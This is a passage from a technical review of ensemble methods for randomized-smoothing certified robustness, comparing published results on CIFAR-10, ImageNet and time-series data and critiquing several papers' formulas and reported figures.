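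The ceiling on the certified radius partly explains this. With 100,000 noise samples at σ = 0.50, no radius can exceed 1.90. The single SmoothAdv network certifies 23.4% of the images at 1.75 or more, and these images account for more than half of its ACR. Their radii can grow by at most 9%, however consistent the votes become. For the single Gaussian-trained network, images this close to the ceiling account for less than a quarter of the ACR.

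Another part of the explanation is that steadier training leaves fewer images for averaging to correct. Sun and colleagues found that training methods with high ACR had more images whose correct-class probability under noise was close to zero, and more whose probability was close to one, than Gaussian augmentation did. Images close to one have little room to improve, while those close to zero usually have a negative mean margin for the correct class, which lower variance cannot fix.

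The accuracies at r = 0 fit this explanation. At σ = 0.50, averaging ten networks raised accuracy by 3.2 points with Gaussian augmentation and by 1.8 with consistency regularization, and lowered it by 0.2 with SmoothAdv. A newly correct prediction adds its whole radius to the ACR, so the Gaussian-trained ensemble gains from additional correctly classified images as well as from larger radii.

SmoothAdv training may also make the ensemble members more alike. If it pushes every network towards the same features, their responses to noise would be more correlated and averaging would remove less variance. Horváth and colleagues estimated the correlation only for Gaussian-trained networks, so this remains a conjecture. The effect could matter most at σ = 1.00, where the ceiling is as high as 3.81, yet the SmoothAdv ensemble gains only 1%.

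### Results on ImageNet

On ImageNet, three networks were enough for gains of 5% to 13% over the strongest member.

| Training method | σ | ACR of the three members | ACR of the ensemble | Gain over the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.25 | 0.512, 0.516, 0.509 | 0.545 | 6% |
| Consistency | 0.50 | 0.793, 0.806, 0.799 | 0.868 | 8% |
| Gaussian | 1.00 | 0.849, 0.856, 0.839 | 0.968 | 13% |
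| Consistency | 1.00 | 1.022, 0.990, 1.006 | 1.108 | 8% |
| SmoothAdv | 1.00 | 1.011, 1.002, 0.927 | 1.065 | 5% |

With consistency regularization at σ = 1.00, the ensemble raised certified accuracy from 43.2% to 44.6% at r = 0, from 24.4% to 28.6% at r = 2.0, and from 16.6% to 20.2% at r = 3.0. Its 8% gain in ACR is twice that of ten networks on CIFAR-10 with the same method and noise level. The number of classes may contribute, because separately trained networks have more opportunity to differ in their runner-up class when there are 1,000 classes.

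The members of the SmoothAdv ensemble are less alike. Horváth and colleagues took them from Salman and colleagues, who had trained them against attacks of three different sizes. At r = 0, the member trained against the largest attacks classifies 32.0% of the images correctly, compared with 40.6% for the best member. The ensemble gets 38.6%, so at small radii it is worse than its best member. From r = 1.0 upwards, it certifies at least as many images as any of its members. A member that is much weaker on some inputs lowers the average margin there, and the variance formula does not account for this because it assumes equal means.

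### Most of the gain comes from the first few members

Horváth and colleagues measured the effect of ensemble size using ResNet20s on CIFAR-10. The smaller ensembles contain the networks that scored best on a separate set of images.

| Training method and σ | 1 member | 3 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 0.25 | 0.434 | 0.486 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.517 |
| Gaussian, 1.00 | 0.538 | 0.579 | 0.590 | 0.592 | 0.597 |
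| Consistency, 0.25 | 0.528 | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.547 | 0.551 |
| Consistency, 1.00 | 0.757 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

In the first row, ensembles of three, five and ten members achieve 63%, 80% and 92% of the ACR increase that fifty members achieve. The variance formula predicts that they remove 68%, 82% and 92% of the variance that fifty members remove, regardless of the correlation. ACR is not proportional to the variance, so the close match is partly luck, but the formula does predict that the gains flatten as members are added. The other rows flatten in a similar way, though less regularly.

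Going from ten members to fifty takes five times the computation and raises the ACR by about 1% or less in every row. Three Gaussian-trained ResNet20s together have less than half the parameters of one ResNet110 but reach a higher ACR, 0.486 compared with 0.450. With consistency regularization, it took five ResNet20s to match the ResNet110, with ACRs of 0.547 and 0.546.

### Variation between random seeds

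Most of these comparisons set one ensemble against one network, so the random seed could explain some of the smaller differences. Horváth and colleagues ran a better test, comparing 50 single ResNet20s with ten ensembles of five. They used two training methods at σ = 0.25, and the table gives the mean and standard deviation over seeds.

| | ACR | r = 0.25 | r = 0.50 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
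| Gaussian, one | 0.435 ± 0.005 | 61.1% ± 1.1 | 43.7% ± 0.9 | 27.6% ± 0.9 |
| Gaussian, five | 0.499 ± 0.003 | 66.6% ± 0.6 | 51.0% ± 0.8 | 36.4% ± 0.4 |
| Consistency, one | 0.520 ± 0.005 | 63.6% ± 0.9 | 54.2% ± 1.0 | 44.3% ± 0.9 |
| Consistency, five | 0.545 ± 0.002 | 64.9% ± 0.7 | 56.9% ± 0.5 | 47.9% ± 0.7 |

The average gain in ACR is 15% with Gaussian augmentation and 5% with consistency regularization. These gains are about 14 and 5 times the standard deviation between single networks, so variation between random seeds cannot explain them. The SmoothAdv ensemble's gain of 0.011 at σ = 1.00 is less certain, because it is only about twice the standard deviation seen here and nobody measured the variation between seeds for that training method and noise level.

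The 15% is also more than the 8% that the two-class formula allows for five members at a correlation of 0.82, which Horváth and colleagues measured on one image. The rest may come from images with a lower correlation, from images that become correctly classified, and from networks that differ in their closest rival class. The published figures do not separate these effects.

### Other ways to measure the perturbation

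The results so far apply to perturbations with limited ℓ₂ norm. Horváth and colleagues repeated the comparison for the ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ norms, using earlier certification methods that replace Gaussian noise with other kinds. The ℓ₀ norm counts how many pixels the attacker changes. Its noise keeps each pixel with a fixed probability (0.8 for the handwritten digits of MNIST, 0.2 for ImageNet) and otherwise gives it a random value. The ℓ₁ norm sums the sizes of the changes, and its certificate uses uniform noise.

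| Norm and data | ACR, one network | Three networks | Ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₀, MNIST | 3.23 pixels | 3.58 | 3.61 |
| ℓ₀, ImageNet | 2.34 pixels | 2.99 | – |
| ℓ₁, CIFAR-10 | 0.571 | 0.610 | 0.622 |

The 28% gain for ℓ₀ on ImageNet is larger than any of the ℓ₂ gains and requires only three networks. The share of images certified against five changed pixels rises from 24.6% to 33.0%. These results suggest that the benefit of averaging does not depend on Gaussian noise, though each row comes from a single comparison without repeated seeds.

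Certified ℓ∞ radii can be calculated from the ℓ₂ results without a separate experiment. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any one input value. If no value changes by more than ε, the ℓ₂ length of the change is at most ε√d, where d is the number of input values. An ℓ₂ radius R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d, and both grow by the same percentage. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5 covers changes of up to about 2 brightness levels out of 255 in every value.

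### Later confirmation and stronger single networks

Liu and colleagues confirmed the pattern in 2023 with their own training method, AdvMacer, which generates adversarial examples as SmoothAdv does and also rewards a large certified radius at those examples. They certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with ResNet110s and 100,000 draws, as Horváth and colleagues had done. Averaging three AdvMacer networks again gave a small gain on top of strong training, and the gain shrank as the noise level rose. The ACR increased from 0.554 to 0.583 at σ = 0.25 (5%), from 0.742 to 0.772 at σ = 0.50 (4%), and from 0.794 to 0.805 at σ = 1.00 (1%). Accuracy on the original images rose by at most 0.4 points.

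Yang and colleagues also call the gain from plain ensembles marginal. Using three networks raised certified accuracy at r = 1.5 from 21.9% to 24.2%. Plain ensembles have still remained a standard baseline. For example, Dong and colleagues compared their masks for time series with a deep ensemble of networks that had the same architecture but different seeds.

The best single networks on CIFAR-10 now have about the same average certified radius (ACR) as the best ensembles of ten networks from 2022. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, the best single networks have an ACR of 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844 at the three noise levels. The best 2022 ensembles had 0.583, 0.756 and 0.855. The two sets of results come from different test images, so differences of this size mean little.

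The ACRs match at σ = 0.50, but the accuracies differ. Sun and colleagues reached 0.760 by concentrating the training on easy images, to show that doing so raises ACR. Their network certifies 23.0% of the images at r = 1.75, compared with 19.8% for the ensemble of ten with consistency regularization, but at r = 0 it gets 59.3% right, compared with 65.0% for the ensemble.

Sun and colleagues' results also suggest that the 20% gain at σ = 0.25 depends partly on a weak baseline. They trained a single network with Gaussian augmentation on four noisy copies of each image at a time and obtained an ACR of 0.486, compared with 0.450 for Horváth and colleagues' single network. The ensemble's ACR of 0.541 is 11% higher than 0.486.

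On ImageNet, the ensembles still have the higher ACR. Ensembles of three networks with consistency regularization reach 0.545, 0.868 and 1.108 at the three noise levels, while the best single networks in the same comparison reach 0.532, 0.846 and 1.071. The ensembles' ACR is 2% to 4% higher, but they need three times as many network evaluations per vote.

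## Weighting the members and training them to differ

Averaging three CIFAR-10 networks trained with SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy at r = 1.5 from 21.9% to 24.2%, a gain that Yang and colleagues call marginal. Horváth and colleagues report relative gains of up to 45%, but the two sets of measurements are closer than these descriptions suggest.

A rise of 2.3 points from 21.9% is a relative gain of 11%, compared with 9% for the ten networks of Horváth and colleagues at the same radius and with the same training method. Their 45% gain comes from Gaussian-trained networks at a radius where a single network certifies very few images. Gaussian-trained networks also gained more in Yang and colleagues' experiments, where averaging three of them added 6.1 points at r = 1.0, while the ten networks of Horváth and colleagues added 7.8. The number of networks explains a small part of the disagreement,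 and the rest comes from the training method and from whether gains are reported as absolute or relative.

### A condition on gradients and margins

Yang and colleagues asked under what conditions an ensemble's prediction stays the same everywhere within distance r of an input. They define margins as differences between output probabilities instead of logits. Let m be the members' average margin for the correct class over a rival, and let g be the gradient of m. Let β bound the curvature, so that moving the input by a distance d changes the gradient of any class probability by at most βd.

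An attacker who moves the input by r can lower the margin by at most r‖g‖ if the gradient stays the same, and by at most a further βr² because the gradient changes along the way. The prediction is safe if m is at least as large as these two losses together. Dividing by r gives the sufficient condition of their theorem:

‖g‖ ≤ m/r − βr.

The necessary condition is the same except for a plus sign before βr. If the margins are linear, β is zero and both conditions reduce to r ≤ m/‖g‖, where m/‖g‖ is the distance to the decision boundary.

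As in the linear approximation, members whose gradients point in different directions (a low ζ_p) make the average gradient shorter. For two networks with equal margins, no curvature and a cosine similarity of 0.5, the theorem and the variance formula both give the ensemble a radius 15% larger than that of its members.

An ordinary network's output can curve so sharply that β is very large and the theorem is of almost no use. Averaging the output probabilities over Gaussian noise reduces this curvature, and Yang and colleagues prove that β is then at most 2/σ².

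This bound is still too loose for the radii of interest. A margin between probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the sufficient condition cannot hold beyond r = 0.71σ. The necessary condition rules nothing out beyond about 0.4σ, because smoothing already keeps the margin's gradient below about 0.8/σ. By comparison, the usual certificate reaches 3.81σ with 100,000 draws. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their condition becomes coarse at large radii, and they certify their ensembles by counting votes in the usual way. The theorem is best read as motivation for a training method.

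### Training the members to differ

Diversity Regularized Training (DRT), which Yang and colleagues based on this theorem, adds two penalties to the training loss for each pair of networks.

The gradient diversity loss is the length of the sum of the two networks' margin gradients. If both gradients have length 4, the sum has length 8 when they point the same way, about 5.7 when they are at right angles and 0 when they are opposite. Training can reduce this loss by increasing the angle between the gradients or by shortening them. The confidence margin loss is the negative of the sum of the two margins, so reducing it makes the margins larger.

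Both penalties use only the noisy training images that both networks classify correctly, and they measure each network's margin against its own runner-up class. Yang and colleagues applied the penalties to pairs of networks because a single sum over all the networks would make sense only if every network had the same runner-up, which happens less often than two networks sharing one.

On MNIST, DRT trained three networks for 90 passes through the data and then fine-tuned them together for another 90 with the penalties added. The members of a DRT ensemble are therefore not independent, unlike those of an ordinary deep ensemble. Some self-ensembles also encourage differences between members, but within one network, by making its output heads orthogonal or having them teach one another in a circle.

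The table gives certified accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with equal weights for all members.

| Base classifier | r = 0 | r = 0.50 | r = 1.00 | r = 1.50 | r = 2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, one | 78.9% | 47.4% | 23.1% | 13.6% | 7.3% |
| Gaussian, three | 80.8% | 53.6% | 29.2% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Gaussian, three with DRT | 81.5% | 57.9% | 34.2% | 24.9% | 16.4% |
| SmoothAdv, one | 68.9% | 54.4% | 34.8% | 21.9% | 15.7% |
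| SmoothAdv, three | 71.8% | 57.8% | 36.2% | 24.2% | 16.0% |
| SmoothAdv, three with DRT | 72.6% | 60.2% | 39.5% | 30.3% | 20.3% |

DRT improves certified accuracy at large radii more than plain averaging does. With DRT, Gaussian-trained networks match the plain SmoothAdv ensemble at r = 1.5 and r = 2.0 without adversarial training.

However, each entry is the best result at that radius over several noise levels, so no single ensemble achieves a whole row. On MNIST, where the penalty weights are also chosen separately for each radius, the row for DRT with SmoothAdv has 99.1% at r = 0 and 34.8% at r = 2.5. But at σ = 1.00, the ensemble that certifies 34.7% or 34.8% at r = 2.5 classifies only about 82% correctly at r = 0. A plain ensemble at that noise level has 95.2% at r = 0 and 24.9% at r = 2.5. The average certified radius (ACR) rises by less than 3%, from 1.765 to 1.812.

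The loss of accuracy appears on ImageNet even when the best result is taken for each radius. With SmoothAdv, DRT raised certified accuracy at r = 2.0 from 28.2% to 30.4% but lowered accuracy at r = 0 from 55.2% to 49.8%, below a single network's 54.6%.

The CIFAR-10 baseline is also weak. The single SmoothAdv network certifies 21.9% at r = 1.5, compared with 28.0% for Horváth and colleagues and 28.6% for Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues reached 30.8% with a plain average of three SmoothAdv networks, about the same as the 30.3% with DRT. Those results come from 500 test images, so small differences mean little. Even so, it is unclear whether DRT would add 6 points to a stronger ensemble.

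Yang and colleagues also trained with each penalty separately. Both helped, the gradient penalty mattered more at large radii, and the combination was best at every radius. A heavier gradient penalty lowers accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones, but at σ = 0.25 a very heavy one ruins the networks. Increasing the margin penalty brings diminishing benefits but does little harm. At large radii, DRT's certified accuracy was 6 to 10 points higher than that of adapted versions of ADP and GAL, two earlier methods that promote diversity without certificates.

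These tests do not show that diversity alone produces the gain, because both penalties also change the individual networks. The gradient penalty can make each network less sensitive to noise, and the margin penalty can make each one more confident.

On MNIST, one training step on 256 images took 1.04 seconds for DRT with Gaussian training, 1.86 seconds for SmoothAdv and 2.52 seconds for DRT with SmoothAdv. DRT therefore adds less time per step than adversarial training does, but it requires a second round of training in which all the networks are trained together.

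### Ways of combining the outputs

Soft voting averages the members' logits or probabilities, while hard voting counts only their top classes. For an ensemble of ten networks trained with consistency regularization, Horváth and colleagues measured a slightly lower average certified radius (ACR) with hard voting (0.574) than with averaged logits (0.583).

Yang and colleagues also tested a max-margin ensemble, in which the prediction comes only from the network with the largest gap between its top two class scores. Suppose two networks score "cat" above "dog" by 0.3 and 0.4, and a third scores "dog" above "cat" by 0.5. Averaging gives "cat", while the max-margin rule gives "dog". The certificate remains valid because the ensemble applies the rule separately to each noisy copy. On CIFAR-10, the two rules' results differed by no more than half a point at any radius.

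Soft voting can also give some members more weight than others. Horváth and colleagues learned weights on a separate set of images, but the weighted ensembles did slightly worse than plain averages. With consistency regularization, the ACR was 0.579 for the weighted ensemble and 0.583 for the plain average. With Gaussian augmentation, it was 0.538 and 0.541. In the variance model, if all members have the same mean margin, variance and covariances, equal weights minimize the variance, so learned weights can only add error.

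SWEEN, the method proposed in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling*, also learns one fixed set of weights. It combines already trained networks, choosing non-negative weights that sum to 1 to minimize a loss on the training data. If the loss is convex, a standard solver finds the best weights. A theorem shows that with enough networks, the result is close to the best possible mixture. However, the number required grows as 1/ε⁴ for a gap of ε, so halving the gap would take 16 times as many networks.

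The SWEEN analysis treats smoothing and averaging as interchangeable. This holds for average probabilities, because the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means, but not for the vote counts in the standard certificate, because choosing the top class is not a linear operation.

Horváth and colleagues object that SWEEN's original results do not certify single inputs. This objection applies to the certification procedure, not to the weights, which can be used with the standard procedure once they are fixed. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, SWEEN with SmoothAdv networks certified 22.4% of CIFAR-10 images at r = 1.5, compared with 24.2% with equal weights.

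### Weights chosen for each input

EsbRS, the ensemble method of Liu and colleagues, instead computes weights for each input. If two networks have margin variances v_1 and v_2 and covariance c, the weighted average varies least when the first network has weight

w_1 = (v_2 − c) / (v_1 + v_2 − 2c),

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. In the earlier example with variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of 1.6, all the weight should go to the steadier network, which gives a variance of 1 instead of 2.05.

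Liu and colleagues print the formula with plus signs in front of both covariance terms, which is an algebraic error. With those signs, the steadier network in the same example gets a weight of 0.68, and the variance is 1.56. Even the correct formula minimizes only the variance, although the weights also change the mean margin and the radius depends on both.

To estimate the variances, the method passes 10 noisy copies of the input through 10 slightly altered versions of each network. The alterations are meant to imitate retraining with a new seed. For two AdvMacer networks at σ = 0.25, the computed weights gave an ACR of 0.576, compared with 0.572 for equal weights, 0.567 for the max-margin rule and 0.554 for a single network.

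The gain of 0.004 is about as large as the variation between single networks that differ only in their seed. Computing the weights increased the certification time from 18.0 to 26.3 seconds per image. A plain average of three AdvMacer networks would take about 27 seconds and had an ACR of 0.583.

The weights also cause a problem for the guarantee, because the algorithm computes them from the original input and its target label. A perturbed input may get different weights and therefore a different base classifier, which the certificate for the original input does not cover. Recomputing the weights on every noisy copy would restore the guarantee but require about 100 times as many network evaluations, and the measured time is much too short for that. Using the label is another problem, because it is unknown when the classifier is in use.

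### Mixing training methods

Networks trained in different ways might make less similar errors, but they also differ in quality. Horváth and colleagues combined a SmoothAdv network and a consistency network, which had ACRs of 0.542 and 0.546 at σ = 0.25, into an ensemble with an ACR of 0.572. Adding a MACER network reduced this to 0.567. MACER training directly rewards large certified radii, but this network had an ACR of only 0.518, although it was accurate at small radii. Adding it raised accuracy at r = 0 from 75.6% to 78.4% and lowered certified accuracy at r = 0.75 from 50.6% to 48.0%.

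They conclude that mixing helps less than averaging similar networks, but they compare mixtures of two or three networks with ensembles of up to ten similar ones. The pair's ACR of 0.572 equals that of the two AdvMacer networks with equal weights.

Liu and colleagues kept the number of networks at three, which makes for a fairer test. The table gives their ACRs on CIFAR-10.

| Base classifier | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
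|---|---|---|---|
| One AdvMacer | 0.554 | 0.742 | 0.794 |
| One MACER | 0.518 | 0.682 | 0.768 |
| Three AdvMacer | 0.583 | 0.772 | 0.805 |
| Three SmoothAdv | 0.576 | 0.777 | 0.801 |
| One AdvMacer, two SmoothAdv | 0.572 | 0.783 | 0.810 |
| Two AdvMacer, one MACER | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.801 |
| One AdvMacer, two MACER | 0.570 | 0.723 | 0.760 |

Ensembles that mixed AdvMacer and SmoothAdv networks had the highest ACR at the two higher noise levels, but at σ = 0.25 they had a lower ACR than ensembles of either type alone. The gains were only 0.005 and 0.006, and the experiments were not repeated with different seeds. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, no mixture beat three AdvMacer networks. Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to lower covariance between different kinds of network, but they infer this from the ACRs and do not report the covariances.

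The harm from weak members is clearer. At σ = 0.50, replacing one of three AdvMacer networks with a MACER network reduced the ACR from 0.772 to 0.728, which is lower than the ACR of a single AdvMacer network. At σ = 1.00, the ensemble with two MACER networks did worse than a single network of either kind. Accuracy can still improve. At σ = 0.50 and r = 0, the ensemble with one MACER network classified 63.6% of images correctly, compared with 58.8% for three AdvMacer networks.

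### Training each member at its own noise level

In CEAR, the method of Sadig and colleagues, each network trains at its own noise level, between 0.125 and 0.375 when the base level is 0.25. CEAR also uses distillation. A teacher network learns from clean images, and its output probabilities then serve as labels for five student networks that train on noisy images. Unlike a single label such as "cat", these probabilities also indicate which other classes an image resembles.

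CEAR combines the students' outputs by taking either their average, weighted in proportion to certified accuracy, or their geometric median. The geometric median is the probability vector with the smallest total distance to the students' vectors, which limits the influence of a few outliers.

Sadig and colleagues write that they smooth each network separately, but in their equations and algorithm they combine the outputs before the vote, so the standard guarantee applies to the ensemble.

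The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.00.

| Base classifier | r = 0 | r = 0.50 | r = 1.00 | r = 1.50 | r = 2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 42% | 23% | 11% | 6% | 1% |
| SWEEN | 43% | 26% | 16% | 9% | 4% |
| CEAR, equal noise levels, weighted | 47% | 26% | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| CEAR, varied noise levels, weighted | 47% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 8% |
| CEAR, varied noise levels, median | 46% | 29% | 18% | 12% | 8% |

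With the weighted average, varying the noise level nearly doubles certified accuracy at r = 1.50 without lowering it at r = 0. At σ = 0.25, it raises certified accuracy at r = 0.75 from 31% to 36% but lowers accuracy at r = 0 from 79% to 76%. The weights themselves probably contribute little. If the five networks have certified accuracies between 40% and 44%, all their weights lie between about 0.19 and 0.21.

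The weighted version also outperformed SWEEN on MNIST, by 58% to 50% at r = 1.5 and σ = 0.50, and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, by 17% to 9% at r = 0.5 and σ = 0.25. At least one TinyImageNet figure must be wrong, because certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius, yet the single network's rises from 7% at r = 0.4 to 9% at r = 0.5.

The CIFAR-10 gains start from a weak baseline. At σ = 1.00 and r = 1.5, Sadig and colleagues certify 6% of images with a single network, while Horváth and colleagues certify 13.8% with a single Gaussian-trained network and 16.4% with a plain ensemble of ten. CEAR's 15% is between Horváth and colleagues' two results, so it is unclear whether varied noise levels would improve a well-trained plain ensemble.

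## One network under several fixed input masks

A deep ensemble needs one training run per member. Dong and colleagues instead train a single network and turn it into five members by hiding different parts of the input. They tested this on time series, such as measurements of chlorine levels in a water network or of a cricket umpire's hand movements.

### From one training run to a certificate

1. In each pass through the training data, add Gaussian noise to every series and then set randomly chosen points to zero. The network learns to classify what remains.
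2. After training, draw m masks (five in the main experiments) and keep the same masks for every input.
3. To certify a series, add one draw of noise and run the network on m copies of that noisy series, each under a different mask.
4. Average the m outputs. The class with the highest average gets one vote.
5. Repeat this for 1,000 noise draws. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A and an upper one on p_B, the probability of the runner-up class.
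6. Put both bounds into a formula by Li and colleagues to get the radius.

A scattered mask keeps each point independently with probability 0.9, or about 149 of the 166 points in the chlorine series. A contiguous mask hides a few unbroken stretches. The paper sets the total hidden length to the keep ratio times the series length, which at 0.9 would hide 90% of the series. The intended factor is presumably the hidden share, 0.1, which would hide about 17 points in stretches of at most 8.

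The data come from a public benchmark collection whose series already have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018, *The UCR Time Series Archive*). Setting a point to zero therefore replaces it with the series mean.

The formula in step 6 uses the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Between the noisy copies of x and the noisy copies of a shifted input x + δ, the divergence of order a is a‖δ‖²/(2σ²). Classifying the copies cannot increase it. The formula finds the smallest divergence that would let B catch up with A, and from it the largest shift that is certainly safe:

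L² = max over a > 1 of −(2σ²/a) ln(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M), with M = [(p_A^(1−a) + p_B^(1−a))/2]^(1/(1−a)).

With p_A = 0.84 and p_B = 0.16, this formula gives a radius of 0.80σ, while Cohen and colleagues' formula gives 0.99σ. If all 1,000 votes agree, the radii are 2.03σ and 2.46σ, respectively. *Position* (2025), which questions how much certificates contribute to security, also finds that Cohen and colleagues' approach has performed best.

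### Problems with the variance lemma

Dong and colleagues support the method with a lemma based on the variance formula for deep ensembles. In terms of the margin, and with q for the keep ratio, it states that the averaged output has variance

((1 + ζ_c(m − 1))/m) v_c + ((1 + ζ_p(m − 1))/m) q² v_p.

Averaging leaves the first term, the training variance, almost unchanged because all the masks share one training run, so ζ_c is close to 1. The masks also add some variation, because hiding different points gives different outputs even without noise. Averaging reduces this added variation, which a network without masks doesn't have.

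The factor q² in the second term is also wrong for a single mask. For a linear classifier with weights w, noise of level σ gives the margin a variance of σ² times the sum of the squared weights. A mask keeps each weight with probability q, so on average it multiplies the variance by q. The factor q² applies to the covariance between two independent masks, because a point contributes only if both masks keep it.

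The lemma also assumes that masking leaves the mean margin unchanged. But in a linear classifier with no constant term, hiding a tenth of the points lowers the mean margin by a tenth on average. The table shows results for such a classifier at q = 0.9, where the margin has a mean and standard deviation of 1 before masking.

| | Mean margin | Standard deviation | p_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.841 |
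| One mask | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.829 |
| Five masks | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.839 |
| Unlimited masks | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.841 |

Five masks reduce the variance by 17%, but the ratio of mean to standard deviation falls by about 1%, and so does the radius. With unlimited masks, the averaged margin is 0.9 times the original margin, so no votes change. The correlation between two masked copies is 0.9 here, for which the lemma would give a p_A of 0.877 with five masks if the mean were unchanged.

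Dong and colleagues justify assuming that masking leaves the mean unchanged by observing that their networks perform equally well with and without masks. A network can learn to make up for missing points, but if it does so by responding more strongly to the remaining points, it also responds more strongly to noise.

A real gain must therefore come from nonlinearity or from the masked training. In a nonlinear network, hiding some points can change how strongly the output depends on the others, so two masked copies may be less correlated than in the linear case. Masked training may also make the network rely less on a few points. If it spreads its weight evenly over four equally informative points instead of using one, the noise in its margin halves.

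The network would keep that second benefit if it ran without masks at prediction time, which would take a fifth of the computation. Testing this would require certifying the mask-trained network on unmasked inputs. The main results compare the mask-trained network, run under five masks, with a network trained without masks, so they combine the effects of mask training and averaging.

In the ablations, which change one setting at a time, certified accuracy on ChlorineConcentration improved with the number of masks, up to about five scattered or ten contiguous ones. Since the training stays the same, this is some separate evidence that averaging helps on this dataset.

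On CricketX, one of three datasets of umpires' signals, certified accuracy was best at high keep ratios, where it nearly matched the method without masks. As the keep ratio approaches 1, the masked copies become identical, so averaging over them has no effect. If differences between the copies were the main benefit, an intermediate keep ratio should do better. At low keep ratios, accuracy fell less with contiguous masks than with scattered ones, perhaps because contiguous masks leave longer recognizable stretches intact.

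The paper also plots the margins for one ChlorineConcentration input over 1,000 noise draws at σ = 0.4. Both kinds of mask gave margins with a similar mean to a single network's but a visibly narrower spread. This agrees with the lemma for that input, but the correlations ζ_c and ζ_p have not been measured for masks.

### Fixed masks and fresh masks

The theorem of Li and colleagues, like that of Cohen and colleagues, holds even if new masks are drawn for every vote, because random processing, like deterministic processing, cannot increase the Rényi divergence. The masks only have to be independent from vote to vote, and their distribution must not depend on the input. Dong and colleagues keep their masks fixed because they believe that the theorem of Li and colleagues requires it.

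Fixed masks may still give larger radii than fresh masks because every vote uses the same set, so differences between sets don't add to the variation between votes. The choice of set only shifts the mean margin for a given input up or down.

A linear classifier with weights of similar size shows how much fixing the masks could matter. With five scattered masks at a keep ratio of 0.9, the noise alone gives the averaged margin a standard deviation of 0.91σ‖w‖, and the random choice of masks alone gives it one of 0.13‖w‖. Fresh masks would therefore lower the margin's ratio of mean to standard deviation by about 6% at σ = 0.4 and by 44% at σ = 0.1, where the masks vary the margin more than the noise does. These reductions are probably too high for the real method, because a network trained with masks should be less sensitive to them.

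Because the masks are fixed, the results depend on which five were drawn. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the results unstable and plan to design better masks. They report their main results as one number per setting, with no spread over masks or training seeds, so the reliability of small differences is unknown.

### Results on six datasets

The experiments used six datasets and three kinds of network. InceptionTime is convolutional, so it detects short patterns anywhere in the series. LSTM-FCN combines a convolutional part with a recurrent one, which processes the series step by step. MACNN uses attention to give some parts of the series more weight than others.

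| Dataset | Training series | Test series | Classes | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration | 467 | 3,840 | 3 | 166 |
| SyntheticControl | 300 | 300 | 6 | 60 |
| CBF | 30 | 900 | 3 | 128 |
| CricketX, CricketY, CricketZ | 390 each | 390 each | 12 | 300 |

The five noise levels (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6) bring the total to 30 settings for each kind of network. Dong and colleagues report that ensembles do better than single networks "in almost every case". The table counts the settings in which masks had a higher average certified radius (ACR) or higher accuracy, with ties counted as losses.

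| Comparison | InceptionTime | LSTM-FCN | MACNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACR above one network, scattered masks | 23 of 30 | 14 | 16 |
| ACR above one network, contiguous masks | 23 | 13 | 17 |
| ACR above five networks, scattered masks | 14 | 6 | 13 |
| ACR above five networks, contiguous masks | 14 | 3 | 16 |
| Accuracy above one network, scattered masks | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Accuracy above one network, contiguous masks | 10 | 9 | 8 |

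With InceptionTime, masks usually gave a higher ACR than one network and did about as well as five networks. With MACNN, they gave a higher ACR than one network only slightly more than half the time. The deep ensemble of five networks was more consistent, with a higher ACR than one network in 25, 24 and 23 of the 30 settings.

Masks usually lowered accuracy. With InceptionTime on ChlorineConcentration at σ = 0.2, for example, contiguous masks raised the ACR from 0.188 to 0.257 but reduced accuracy from 74.6% to 70.6%. Five separate networks had a lower ACR than the masked network (0.201) but higher accuracy (75.4%).

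The losses were heaviest on SyntheticControl. With InceptionTime at σ = 1.6, one network classified 98.7% of the series correctly, compared with 65.7% under contiguous masks and 45.0% under scattered ones. These series have only 60 points, so with this much noise each point probably matters more than in a longer series.

Dong and colleagues attribute LSTM-FCN's weak results to the way it processes input step by step, so that one missing value can distort everything that follows. They argue that convolutional networks can fill small gaps from neighbouring points. The accuracies partly support this, since both kinds of mask lowered LSTM-FCN's accuracy in all 15 cricket settings. But scattered masks also lowered MACNN's accuracy in all 15, although the paper recommends masks for attention-based networks. No experiment isolates the recurrent part of LSTM-FCN, so the explanation is still a conjecture.

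Training one network with masks takes much less time than training five separate networks. On ChlorineConcentration, one InceptionTime network took 276.5 units of time to train, five took 1,338.1, and a single network took 274.5 with scattered masks and 275.2 with contiguous masks. The paper doesn't name the unit, but seconds are plausible for 1,000 passes over 467 short series. On the other datasets, five networks took between 4.8 and 5.6 times as long as one. Certification with masks still takes as much computation as with five separate networks.

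### Wrong predictions and the average radius

The standard definition of ACR counts wrong predictions as zero, so the ACR can't exceed the accuracy times the largest possible radius. On ChlorineConcentration at σ = 1.6, one InceptionTime network has an accuracy of 54.8%. With 1,000 draws, the largest possible radius is 3.94 even under the more generous formula of Cohen and colleagues. The ACR can therefore be at most 2.16, but the reported value is 3.228.

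At σ = 0.1, all 36 ACRs reported for the cricket datasets exceed the same kind of limit, so this is not an isolated misprint. The most likely explanation is that the average covers only correct predictions. In that case, a method can raise its ACR by misclassifying difficult inputs, which removes their small radii from the average.

On this assumption, multiplying each reported ACR by the accuracy recovers the standard ACR. The table shows four settings before and after this correction.

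| Setting | One network | Five networks | Scattered masks | Contiguous masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
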